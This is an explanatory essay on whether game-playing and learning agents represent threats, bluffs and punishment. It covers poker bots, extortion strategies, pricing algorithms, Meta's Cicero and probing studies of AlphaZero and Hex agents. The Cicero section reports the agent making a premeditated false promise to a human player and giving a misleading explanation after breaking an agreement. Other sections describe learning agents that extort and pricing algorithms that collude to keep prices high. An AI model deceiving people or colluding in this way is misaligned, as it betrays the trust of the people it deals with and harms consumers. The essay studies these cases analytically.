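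ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I'm neither shaken nor stirred* quotes Noam Brown, one of the program's two creators, as telling the BBC that when the bot bluffs, "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", and that bluffing is just the way to make the most money. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, he explains the bluffing with essentially the argument from Kuhn's game, that if the program bet only with good hands, its opponents would know to fold.

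Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained in *Science AMA Series* that Libratus, their earlier two-player program, used only its own cards, the shared cards and the public actions in the current hand. It didn't use signs of nervousness or its opponents' cards, even those they had revealed. It aimed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against any opponent.

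Brown is in a good position to know that no part of the program has a label for deception. The program still accounts for what its opponents could infer. Before acting, Pluribus calculates how it would play every hand it might hold in that situation, and it balances its bets across those hands. These calculations track something close to an opponent's uncertainty about its cards. Since deception concerns what others believe, Pluribus seems to have some of what the concept requires without having the concept itself.

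*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive systems, counts the program's bluffs as deception. It defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and deliberately doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. So the survey could be right about the bluffs' effects even if Brown is right about the program's point of view. But equilibrium bluffing doesn't fit even this definition well. In Kuhn's game, an opponent who holds the queen and knows the strategy will correctly conclude that a bet is a bluff one time in four. The bluff hides the card without giving this opponent a false belief about how likely a bluff is.

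### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

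In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player can force a fixed relationship between the two long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. If the extortioner averages s_X points per round and the opponent averages s_Y, the extortion equation is

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

The 1 is the score from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much above that score as the opponent does. The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round.

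| Previous round (extortioner, opponent) | Scores | Probability of cooperating next | Change in cooperation × 26 | (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows why the strategy works. The fourth column gives the change from the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, to its probability of cooperating next. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column contains the same numbers, so it must also average zero, which is the extortion equation with χ = 3.

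An opponent who always cooperates gets the best score available against this strategy. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91 points, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. The opponent can score above 1 only by letting the extortioner's score rise three times as far above 1.

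This fits Schelling's definition quite well, because the extortioner can lose a lot by sticking to the strategy. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which copies the extortioner's previous move, the two long-run scores must be equal, and the extortion equation then allows only a score of 1 each. The extortioner could have had 3 per round by cooperating. Press and Dyson compare the situation of an opponent who understands the strategy to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

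Whether "extortion" is the right word depends on the baseline. By giving in, the opponent gains 0.91 points per round over mutual defection, which makes the strategy look like a stingy offer, but loses 1.09 relative to mutual cooperation. The four probabilities are the same under either baseline. Even the factor of 3 isn't stored in the strategy, so an observer has to derive it from the probabilities and the payoffs.

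Press and Dyson worked out the strategy mathematically, but learning agents have since discovered it too. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained an agent against opponents that were still learning. After each episode of the repeated game, the agent observed both players' current strategies and chose its own for the next episode. It was trained to maximize its total score over the opponent's entire learning process. Against a naive learner, which keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score, the agent learned to extort. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier method had learned this strategy.

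The extortion equation helps to explain this result. The opponent's score can rise only if the extortioner's rises three times as fast, so an opponent that keeps improving its own score moves towards full cooperation and raises the extortioner's score even more. To discover this, the agent needed training that counted the opponent's later behaviour as part of the result, but it didn't need a description of extortion. When two of these agents trained against each other, they ended up cooperating, so the same objective can produce extortion or cooperation depending on the opponent.

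### Punishment by pricing algorithms

Two shops that sell similar goods face much the same dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if prices stay high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), an influential experiment by Calvano and colleagues, simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market.

The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for each action in each situation. After setting a price, the algorithm updates one entry:

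Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the situation, a is the price, and π is the profit the algorithm has just earned. The last term is the highest estimate for the new situation s′, discounted by δ because future profit is worth a little less. The constant α sets how fast the algorithm learns. The main version of the experiment had two sellers and 15 possible prices, and each algorithm used only the two prices from the previous period as its situation. Each table therefore covered 225 situations and held 3,375 numbers.

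The algorithms learned to charge high prices even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded with its own cut, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next several periods. This punishment usually made the first price cut unprofitable.

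An economist would call this a price war in response to cheating. In the table, it is a set of entries in which a low price has the highest estimate when the rival's last price was low. Unlike Row in the small game, the algorithm doesn't need a binding move, because lowering its price and then returning to high prices has the highest estimated value given how its rival responds. This resembles one of Schelling's warnings in that the algorithm follows its own incentives at each step. But those incentives exist only because both algorithms learned to respond to each other in this way.

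High prices alone are weak evidence of punishment. Abada and Lambin showed in 2023 that seemingly collusive behaviour can come from algorithms that explore too little and settle on high prices before they learn that undercutting is profitable. The forced price cut is much better evidence because it shows how the algorithm reacts to undercutting, although it still doesn't show that the prospect of punishment raised prices.

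*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learners that play against themselves learn a strategy called Pavlov instead of constant defection. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. After one player defects, both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. An observer would call that round of mutual defection punishment, but the strategy consists only of one action for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

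*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) shows that high prices don't require punishment. One seller uses any algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single price would have. The other seller chooses prices to maximise its own profit against that algorithm. Prices end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller can't react to what the first one does. A regulator who searched these programs for threats would find none, even though customers were paying too much.

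These learners don't search when they choose a price, so they aren't search-based agents in the strict sense. But they show that optimisation can produce a punishment without a description of one, and a search that starts from such learned values could do the same.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined search with negotiation in ordinary language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances as they compete for territory on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but any two players can gain at the expense of the rest, so players have many chances to make offers, promises and threats.

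Brown, who also worked on Cicero, explains in a talk abstract that it infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations, plans its moves, and then generates messages to further its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players. Meta had tried to make it honest, partly by training it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

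*AI Deception* argues that this failed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. The survey calls this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

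Cicero stores more of the information an observer would use to identify a bluff or a threat than the poker programs or the pricing algorithms do. It explicitly plans its own moves and predicts those of the other players, and it bases its messages on both. But a plan is only a set of moves, such as sending a fleet to the North Sea. An observer would have to compare a move with Cicero's earlier messages to tell whether it breaks a promise. The planner could choose the move because it scores well, without making that comparison.

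For this reason, the transcripts don't quite establish that Cicero intended to betray England when it made the promise. The order of the messages suggests that it did, but Cicero revises its plans as the conversation goes on, so a series of separately chosen messages could look like one long deception. The moves Cicero was planning when it sent each message would be better evidence. If it was already planning to attack when it promised to defend England, the promise was false, even if no part of the program classified it as a lie.

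## What it takes to represent a concept

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is useful to know about an opponent, because less valuable pieces can easily attack a queen that comes out early. The designer added that one could usually count on chasing it around the board. But the rival program had no rule about moving the queen early, and although it explicitly represented many other things, none of those representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

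Dennett raised the example in a review of a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that having a belief means having an internal symbol with the same content. Dennett concluded that the habit emerged from computations about other things, and he expected the link between people's beliefs and their brain processes to be just as indirect. If he was right, "White threatens mate" could be a good description of what an engine is doing even if nobody finds a state in the engine with that meaning.

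### Information without a symbol

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, accepts that such descriptions are useful but asks where the information is if no symbol holds it. He first sets aside an easy case, in which a program has a rule to deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating. The rule doesn't mention the queen, but when the program runs, it produces the goal of deploying the queen, so the goal is explicit. One therefore has to look at what the program constructs while it runs, as well as at its code.

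In the case that interests Cummins, no such goal appears. The order in which the program does things may carry the information. Cummins imagines a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it is checking capacitors, the power supply must have passed, though nothing in memory records this. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first and get to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few moves score well in the opening, so the program will often get to the queen too early.

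Null-move search carries information about threats in much the same way. Unless Black is in check, the program examines Black's real replies only after finding that a pass isn't good enough. While it examines them, the stage of the search indicates that White probably threatens something, even if the program has discarded the score of the pass.

Information can also lie partly in the environment. Directions like "two lefts, then a right" can lead someone to Cummins's house, but nobody could work out its location from them without a map or a trip. In the chess version, the program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves only the queen to protect the program's knights. The program therefore brings its queen out early, and Cummins remarks that this is then really the opponent's goal. The price wars between learning algorithms are partly like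 this too, since a low price works as a punishment only if a rival in the market loses by it.

A chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that this program believes it should deploy its queen early. The programmer believed that, and the program just executes the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and reasons from them. For Cummins, a state can count as knowledge or belief only if it exists in the running system, can serve as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence.

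By this standard, the rule behind Stockfish's old threat bonuses was only an instruction. The programmers thought that a safe pawn's attack on a piece deserved a bonus, and the engine added it. Cummins also points out that a program's code, if stored on a disk, is a representation for the software that runs the program, not for the program itself. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* similarly distinguishes representations in a system from representations for the system. The row for threats in Stockfish's debugging table is only a representation in the system, because the search never reads it.

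Fodor replied in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* that the queen example is not a counterexample to his theory. No computer could represent all of its rules explicitly. Some have to be built into the way the machine works, because otherwise it would be like a blackboard with instructions written on it, and nothing would happen. Fodor's theory requires explicit representation of whatever the system reasons with, which in a chess program includes actual and possible positions. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If the thought about the queen is never a step in the program's reasoning, the theory doesn't require the program to have a symbol for it.

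This suggests we can test whether an agent represents threats by looking for a step in its computation that takes a threat as input. H. G. Muller's engine has such a step, since the routine that sorts moves reads the square of the stored threat. The steps in plain minimax take only positions and numbers.

Fodor, Dennett and Cummins mostly disagree about whether attributing a belief can explain behaviour when the belief isn't one of its internal causes, and hardly at all about what happens inside the chess program. Fodor thinks it can't. Chandler tries to answer him on Dennett's behalf by appealing to function. Some fungi form loops that strangle roundworms, and we can explain this by saying that the fungus wants to eat the worm, because the function of the loops is to help it do so. The planets obey Kepler's laws without tacitly believing them, because their motion has no function.

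Chandler applies this to the chess program too, suggesting that it tacitly wants its queen out early. That doesn't seem right, because on Cummins's most interesting versions of the story, nobody designed the program to do this and the habit is a flaw. The account may fit threats better. If training raises AlphaZero's prior for a rook move because the move prepares mate, then making the threat is arguably part of the higher prior's function.

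### The intentional stance and the lookup table

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires. An opponent could predict the computer's next move from the physical stance, by tracing the electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. The physical stance is mostly useful for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions and assume that it works as designed, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has certain goals and information and will choose the most rational move.

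Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs were misplaced. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same if people talk about stored information and goals instead. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a machine when repairing it.

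Chess supports this view. We can correctly predict that a good program will give mate on e8 if Black allows it, whether the program is hand-written or a neural network, although the two kinds have very little in common internally.

But predictive success supports only the attributions that the predictions depend on. Suppose two moves have the same minimax value, and one threatens a fork while the other threatens nothing. An engine that wanted to make threats would choose the first. A plain minimax engine's choice would depend on how it breaks ties. So even from the intentional stance, we can say that this engine will carry out its threats, but we have no reason to say that it tries to make them.

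The main objection to relying on prediction is that the same attributions could apply to a lookup table. If a program only looked up its moves in a table listing a strong engine's move for every chess position, it would play exactly like the engine, and the intentional stance would work equally well for both. Shannon considered such a table in 1950 and rejected it because it would need around 10^43 entries. But smaller tables are in everyday use. Chess programs consult tables of perfect play for endings with seven pieces or fewer, and the pricing algorithms also chose their prices from tables.

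A defender of Dennett could accept this and say that the table deserves the same description as the engine. Another answer is that no real machine could store the full table, so anything that plays this well must be exploiting regularities in the game. The second answer seems largely right, but the regularities need not include threats.

The same dispute has come up over language models. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that at least some of their behaviour comes from processing representations, rather than all of it from memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". Yetman treats this as a question about which kind of algorithm a model runs, and leaves open whether its representations amount to concepts or beliefs.

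### When information counts as explicit

Dennett later gave his own definition of explicit representation, which Chandler quotes. It requires a physical structure in the functionally relevant place in the system, an interpretation of that structure, and a mechanism for reading it. Information is implicit if the explicitly stored information logically implies it, and potentially explicit if the system could derive it. It is tacit if the system neither stores nor implies it but still follows it, as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic.

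In the worked tree, the size of the knight's threat is implicit as long as the program keeps both the +5.0 and the +0.3. It is potentially explicit only if the program can also pick out those two values and subtract them. If alpha-beta has left only a lower bound on the value of ignoring the fork, the size isn't implicit.

Logical implication is a very generous standard. The rules of chess and the current position imply every threat on the board, every forced win and the result of perfect play, so any program that stores the rules and the position would have all of this information implicitly. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) judges explicitness by how easily the system can get at the information. As Chandler describes it, the system must do so in constant time, meaning that access takes no longer as the problem gets bigger. The stored square in Muller's engine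 meets this requirement because reading it always takes one step, but a mate in six that the program would have to search for does not, because the work multiplies with every extra move.

The constant-time criterion is hard to apply to neural networks. AlphaZero's network runs every position through the same 20 blocks of layers, so everything it computes takes constant time. Taken literally, the criterion would make all of it explicit in the input, including whatever takes the network all 20 blocks to work out. It seems better to treat explicitness as a matter of degree, as *Explicitness with psychological ground* also proposes. Information is then more explicit when the later parts of the network need to do less work to read it.

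One reason to prefer simple probes is that if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect a threat, the next layer could probably detect it too. A large, complicated probe may instead be computing the answer itself. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026) similarly sort accounts of neural representation by whether they require only that a state carries information, that the system can also use the information, or that it does use it.

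### Four conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests that researchers can run on a network. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding developed the tests for language models, but they also make sense for chess. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks, not as a complete definition of representation.

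To test for information, researchers train a probe on some inputs and test it on others. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property without the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The probe's average loss on new inputs measures how far its predictions are from the truth. On average, this loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property.

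Suppose half of the test positions contain a threat, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss is 0.3 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.7 bits of information about threats. If only 5% of the positions contain a threat, H(Z) is about 0.29 bits, and the same loss is no evidence that the activations carry information about threats. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted a 5% chance of a threat would have a slightly lower loss.

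Carrying information about something is a weak condition for representing it. Smoke carries information about fire, and as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state that represents it. The giant lookup table is an extreme case. The active entry determines whether there is a threat, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. But the table would fail Harding's practical test, because a probe trained on some entries would have no basis for predicting whether the others involve a threat.

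To test whether a network uses some information, researchers remove it and check whether the network's output gets worse. The removal has to work against every plausible probe, since the network may read the information differently from the probe they trained, and it has to leave other properties intact. In Harding's example, BERT, an early language model, chooses between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence about a man with some children. If BERT becomes equally likely to choose either word when researchers delete the information about singular and plural, it appears to have been using that information. But the deletion may also have damaged information about the sentence's structure, which alone could explain the result. Similarly, deleting information about threats from a chess network could easily damage information about which pieces are active, because active pieces tend to make threats.

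Measuring use by whether the output gets worse when a state is deleted also misses information that the network uses badly. If a network had a state for bringing the queen out early, deleting it would probably improve its play. Yetman's account avoids this problem because it requires the information to enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, but doesn't require that behaviour to succeed. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. So it seems better to ask whether changing a state changes the network's moves in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents.

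Misrepresenting a position is different from lacking information about it. Suppose a network defends against a knight fork that White can't actually play, because moving the knight would expose White's king. If researchers correct only the part of the activations that indicates a threat, and the network then finds a better move, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the position. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that judges whether two inputs are the same and is almost always right. When it gives the wrong answer for two different inputs, a natural explanation is that it represented them as the same.

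Requiring that a representation can be wrong helps to separate representations from mere correlations. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without a fire isn't an error. Yetman's own conditions don't mention error, however, and Yetman considers them jointly sufficient.

A state could meet all of Harding's conditions and still respond only to one narrow pattern, such as a rook attacking an undefended queen on an open file. Such a state would fall well short of a concept of a threat. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, according to which a thinker must be able to recombine their concepts freely. Someone who can think that the rook is under attack and that the bishop is in the corner should also be able to think that the bishop is under attack and that the rook is in the corner.

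Generality is a reasonable fourth condition. The same state should represent threats in new positions, whether a rook is threatening mate or a knight is threatening a fork. Other parts of the network should also be able to combine it with information about who is making the threat, what the target is and which replies would stop it. Researchers can test the first requirement by training a probe on one kind of threat and testing it on another. They could test the second by trying to change only the target of a threat inside the network, say from the rook to the queen, and checking whether the network now defends the queen.

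Evans was writing about thinkers, and no chess network could fully satisfy his constraint, because it can't apply the idea of a threat to anything outside chess. A more practical question is how general a state is. One could also drop the generality requirement and say that a narrow state still represents something, just not threats in general. This is partly a choice about words, but it affects what a successful probe for one kind of threat would show.

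### Two engines compared

The table applies the conditions to a plain minimax engine that evaluates only material, and to the same engine with a hand-written threat term like Stockfish's.

| Condition | Plain minimax | With a threat term |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Spread across the tree | In one number, for some threats |
| Use | No | In the evaluation, but not as a threat in the search |
| Misrepresentation | Not of threats | Depends on what the number stands for |
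| Generality | In behaviour only | Limited to listed patterns |

Probes are unnecessary in a hand-written program because one can change any number exactly. Changing the +5.0 in the worked tree to +0.3 removes the threat, since Black then loses nothing by ignoring the fork. The plain engine still plays the knight move, so it wasn't using the tree's information about the threat.

The engine can misjudge a position. Its +5.0 might be too high because the search stopped just before Black could trap the knight. But correcting the score to +0.9 wouldn't change the move either, so this error doesn't count as misrepresenting a threat. The search handles mates, forks and promotions equally well, so its behaviour is very general, but no internal state recurs from one threat to the next.

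The number that the threat term calculates is such a state, though the term misses threats like the mate on e8. The number also affects play. If a programmer sets it to zero and leaves mobility and king safety unchanged, the engine will choose differently wherever the bonus had decided between two moves. But the search receives only the total, so it can't treat the bonus as a sign of a threat. The engine therefore uses information about threats in its evaluation but not in its search.

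Whether the function can misrepresent a threat is harder to settle. Suppose a piece attacks a poorly defended rook but can't capture it without exposing its own king, and the function adds its bonus anyway. The number is wrong if it stands for threats, but if it stands for attacks on poorly defended pieces, it is right and the programmers' mistake was to reward such attacks even when they threaten nothing. Removing the bonus in this position might improve the engine's play on either reading, so Harding's test doesn't decide between them. The name threats() favours the first reading, but it is only there for the programmers.

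"Does it have the concept of a threat?" is therefore several questions, and someone could consistently answer yes to one and no to another. From the intentional stance, both engines are good candidates for having threats to carry out. Cummins would probably say that neither has beliefs about threats, because neither can use a representation of a threat as a premise. On Harding's conditions, only the engine with the threat term is a serious candidate, and its case is weaker if generality is also required.

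A program's representation of threats can be general in one way but not in another. Muller's engine can record almost any kind of threat, but the record contains little more than a move and a square. Victoria, the go-moku program, can combine threats with each other, but it recognises only threats to make lines of stones.

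## What probes find in AlphaZero

Unlike Muller's engine and Victoria, AlphaZero's network keeps no records of threats that a programmer can look up. Researchers therefore have to start with Harding's first condition and check whether the network's activations carry any information about threats.

### How the probes work

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function c that gives each position a number. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116. This definition is far weaker than Evans's Generality Constraint, because nearly any way of scoring a position counts as a concept, but it specifies exactly what a probe should predict.

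Two of the functions matter most here. Stockfish's overall threat score subtracts one side's bonuses from the other's, so it is zero both when the two sides have equally serious threats and when neither side threatens anything. The other function, has_mate_threat, is true if the opponent could give mate in one move after a pass. This is a null-move test limited to mate in one, so it fits the definition of a board threat much better. After White moves the rook to the e-file in the first example, has_mate_threat is true for Black, although Stockfish's threat bonuses don't count this threat.

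The researchers sampled positions from 100,000 recorded games, ran them through AlphaZero's network and stored the activations z after each block. A probe predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations:

ĉ = w · z + b

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

mean of (ĉ − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

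The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, with its strength set by the constant λ. This penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. The researchers kept the probes simple so that they wouldn't compute the answer themselves.

On positions that the probe hasn't seen, the score for a numerical concept is

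r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions contain the concept, and the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. Guessing then scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained probes to predict random numbers from the activations, to check that the probes couldn't fit just any target. They also trained probes on the network's raw input, which is mostly the placement of the pieces. The network can't add information to its input, but it can make the information easier to extract. If a probe does better on the activations than on the raw input, the network has made the concept more explicit.

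Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained chess agents on small boards. On a 6 × 6 board, their probe could detect mate threats at the start of training, when the network's weights were still random. They attributed this to the network's size and to connections that carry information forward from layer to layer. A probe's success therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the concept, so one also has to check how much the accuracy improves during training. McGrath and colleagues could do this because they probed copies of AlphaZero's network saved throughout a million training steps.

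### The threat score fades, but mate threats don't

Many of the probes began to improve after about 32,000 training steps, and a second run gave very similar results. In the trained network, the probes predicted Stockfish's threat score relatively poorly. Their accuracy peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. The probes for mate threats did much better, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. Probes also accurately predicted whether the opponent could capture the player's queen.

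The poor result on the threat score may be because AlphaZero computes the same threats as Stockfish but values them differently, or because the information is spread over too many activations for a sparse probe. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an imagined set of 64 activations, one for each square, that marks the location of a queen under attack. The network would have all the information, but a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often. This problem would presumably be worse when probing for a score that adds up many kinds of threat than when probing for a single kind.

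Some evidence suggests that the two programs value threats differently. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probed the neural network that had replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and also found a poor match with the hand-written threat score. But in positions where the network and the old evaluation disagreed about which side was clearly better, the network was generally better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns that could promote. This finding comes from inspecting the positions by hand, so it is suggestive rather than a measurement. Still, a network can apparently respond well to threats while matching Stockfish's threat score badly.

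McGrath and colleagues suggest that the drop in later blocks occurs because the network either uses the information and then discards it, or encodes it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. In the first case, the threat score would resemble an intermediate result that the network uses on the way to a move but not in the final blocks.

When a linear probe's accuracy falls, we can't conclude that the network has lost the concept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. But the network was reconstructing the position almost perfectly, so the information must have been there, and a probe with hidden layers did find it. AlphaZero's blocks have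 far more room than 32 numbers, so they are under less pressure to compress, but the same caution applies to them.

### How much look-ahead the mate-threat result implies

To detect a mate threat, the network has to account for a move the opponent hasn't made yet. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without search, and they attribute this to the training of the policy network.

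A network doesn't need a policy part to learn about some threats. The Stockfish network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* learns only to evaluate positions, yet it can assess some threats that Stockfish's hand-written evaluation would need a search to find.

McGrath and colleagues found further evidence of look-ahead without using labelled concepts. They broke the activations down into recurring patterns and plotted each one on the chessboard. One pattern in the first block showed the player's available diagonal moves, but only up to three squares. Longer moves appeared in later blocks. This makes sense because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so information about a distant bishop takes several layers to reach a square. A pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which probably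 helps with exchanges. The researchers could interpret only some of the 720 patterns, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained.

The most surprising evidence comes from the errors of a probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score from block 10. The worst 0.05% of these errors included 12 positions where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often without giving anything up for it. Stockfish's evaluation can omit such captures because its search accounts for them. The probe had apparently picked up information about the capture from the activations, even though its training target left it out.

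Twelve positions is a small sample, but the researchers say this was the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried. These errors are also harder to attribute to the probe's own computation, because detecting the captures made its predictions worse.

None of this shows that the network has a state for mate threats in particular. McGrath and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the positions contained a mate threat, but those positions tend to differ from the others in many other ways. For example, the king is more likely to be exposed and to have enemy pieces near it. A probe that detected only danger to the king could therefore do fairly well. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this problem, as McGrath and colleagues point out, because the same correlation will usually hold there.

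A stricter comparison would match each mate threat with a nearly identical position in which the threat fails. In the rook example, Black's h-pawn could stand on h6 instead of h7, which gives the king an escape square. The rook, the open file and the unguarded back rank would be the same, but the rook could no longer give mate on e8. A probe that classified both positions in such pairs correctly would be much better evidence that the network represents the threat itself.

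A successful probe could also mean quite different things depending on which definition of the concept its labels followed. In their small-board study, Hammersborg and Strümke define has_mate_threat in one place as checkmate being available and in another as the opponent being able to give mate in a single move. If the first definition means that the player to move can give mate, it describes an immediate win, which can be identified without imagining a pass, and only the second describes a threat against that player.

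Hammersborg and Strümke's agent for a 4 × 5 board played strongly, drawing almost all of its games against itself, which is the correct result with best play. Yet probes detected only weakly whether it was in check. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to be important because it restricts which moves are legal, and their agent for the 6 × 6 board did learn to encode it. In a small enough game, an agent may not need a concept that seems indispensable to people, or it may encode the concept in a form that these probes miss.

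### Hex: search uses a concept before the network encodes it

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges wins. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent for a 9 × 9 board in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. When the agent moved first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong Hex program.

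They tested nine concepts that Hex players use. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of Black's stones have two empty cells between them, and Black can connect them by filling either cell. If White takes one cell, Black takes the other. White's move into the bridge is therefore a board threat, because White will cut the connection next turn unless Black responds.

The researchers built about 2,500 boards for each concept. The boards without the concept contained the same number of stones, but with the stones of the pattern scattered at random. This is a stricter comparison than the one in the chess study, because a probe can't succeed by noticing that one kind of board is more crowded. They also repeated the test on shuffled boards, and measured

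selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

The shuffling rearranges the cells of every board in the same way. The boards keep all of their original information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones, so if a probe is right on 95% of the real boards and 70% of the shuffled ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. High selectivity suggests that the network processes real Hex patterns differently from meaningless ones.

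Selectivity was high for most concepts and highest for patterns already connected to the edges, where using the pattern would decide the game. Probes found these patterns most easily in the network's last layers, while the middle layers were better for patterns that would matter only later in the game.

Lovering and colleagues then tested whether the agent could use the concepts. For each, they set up 100 boards on which the agent would win if it gave the right replies and lose otherwise. In the bridge test, White plays into the bridge and Black has to fill the other cell. By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for the bridge and the other six patterns that help a player connect.

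These results don't establish that the agent used each specific concept. In every test, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so the agent could have passed by following a general rule to block it. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that the agent's results differed somewhat between concepts. They also didn't check whether the agent failed to use a concept on the same boards where the probe failed to detect it, so they can't conclude that the encoding caused the good moves.

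The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and it passed them earlier with search than the policy network did alone. Its play also began to improve before the probes did, except for ladders (long sequences of forced moves along an edge), which the probes could easily detect from the start. This order fits the earlier account of training, in which the network learns from the search.

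So for part of training, the agent answered threats to its bridges while probes found little evidence that the network represented bridges. Search evidently produced much of this behavior by checking what would happen. Someone who tested only the agent's moves at that stage might have credited the network with a concept it had barely begun to encode.

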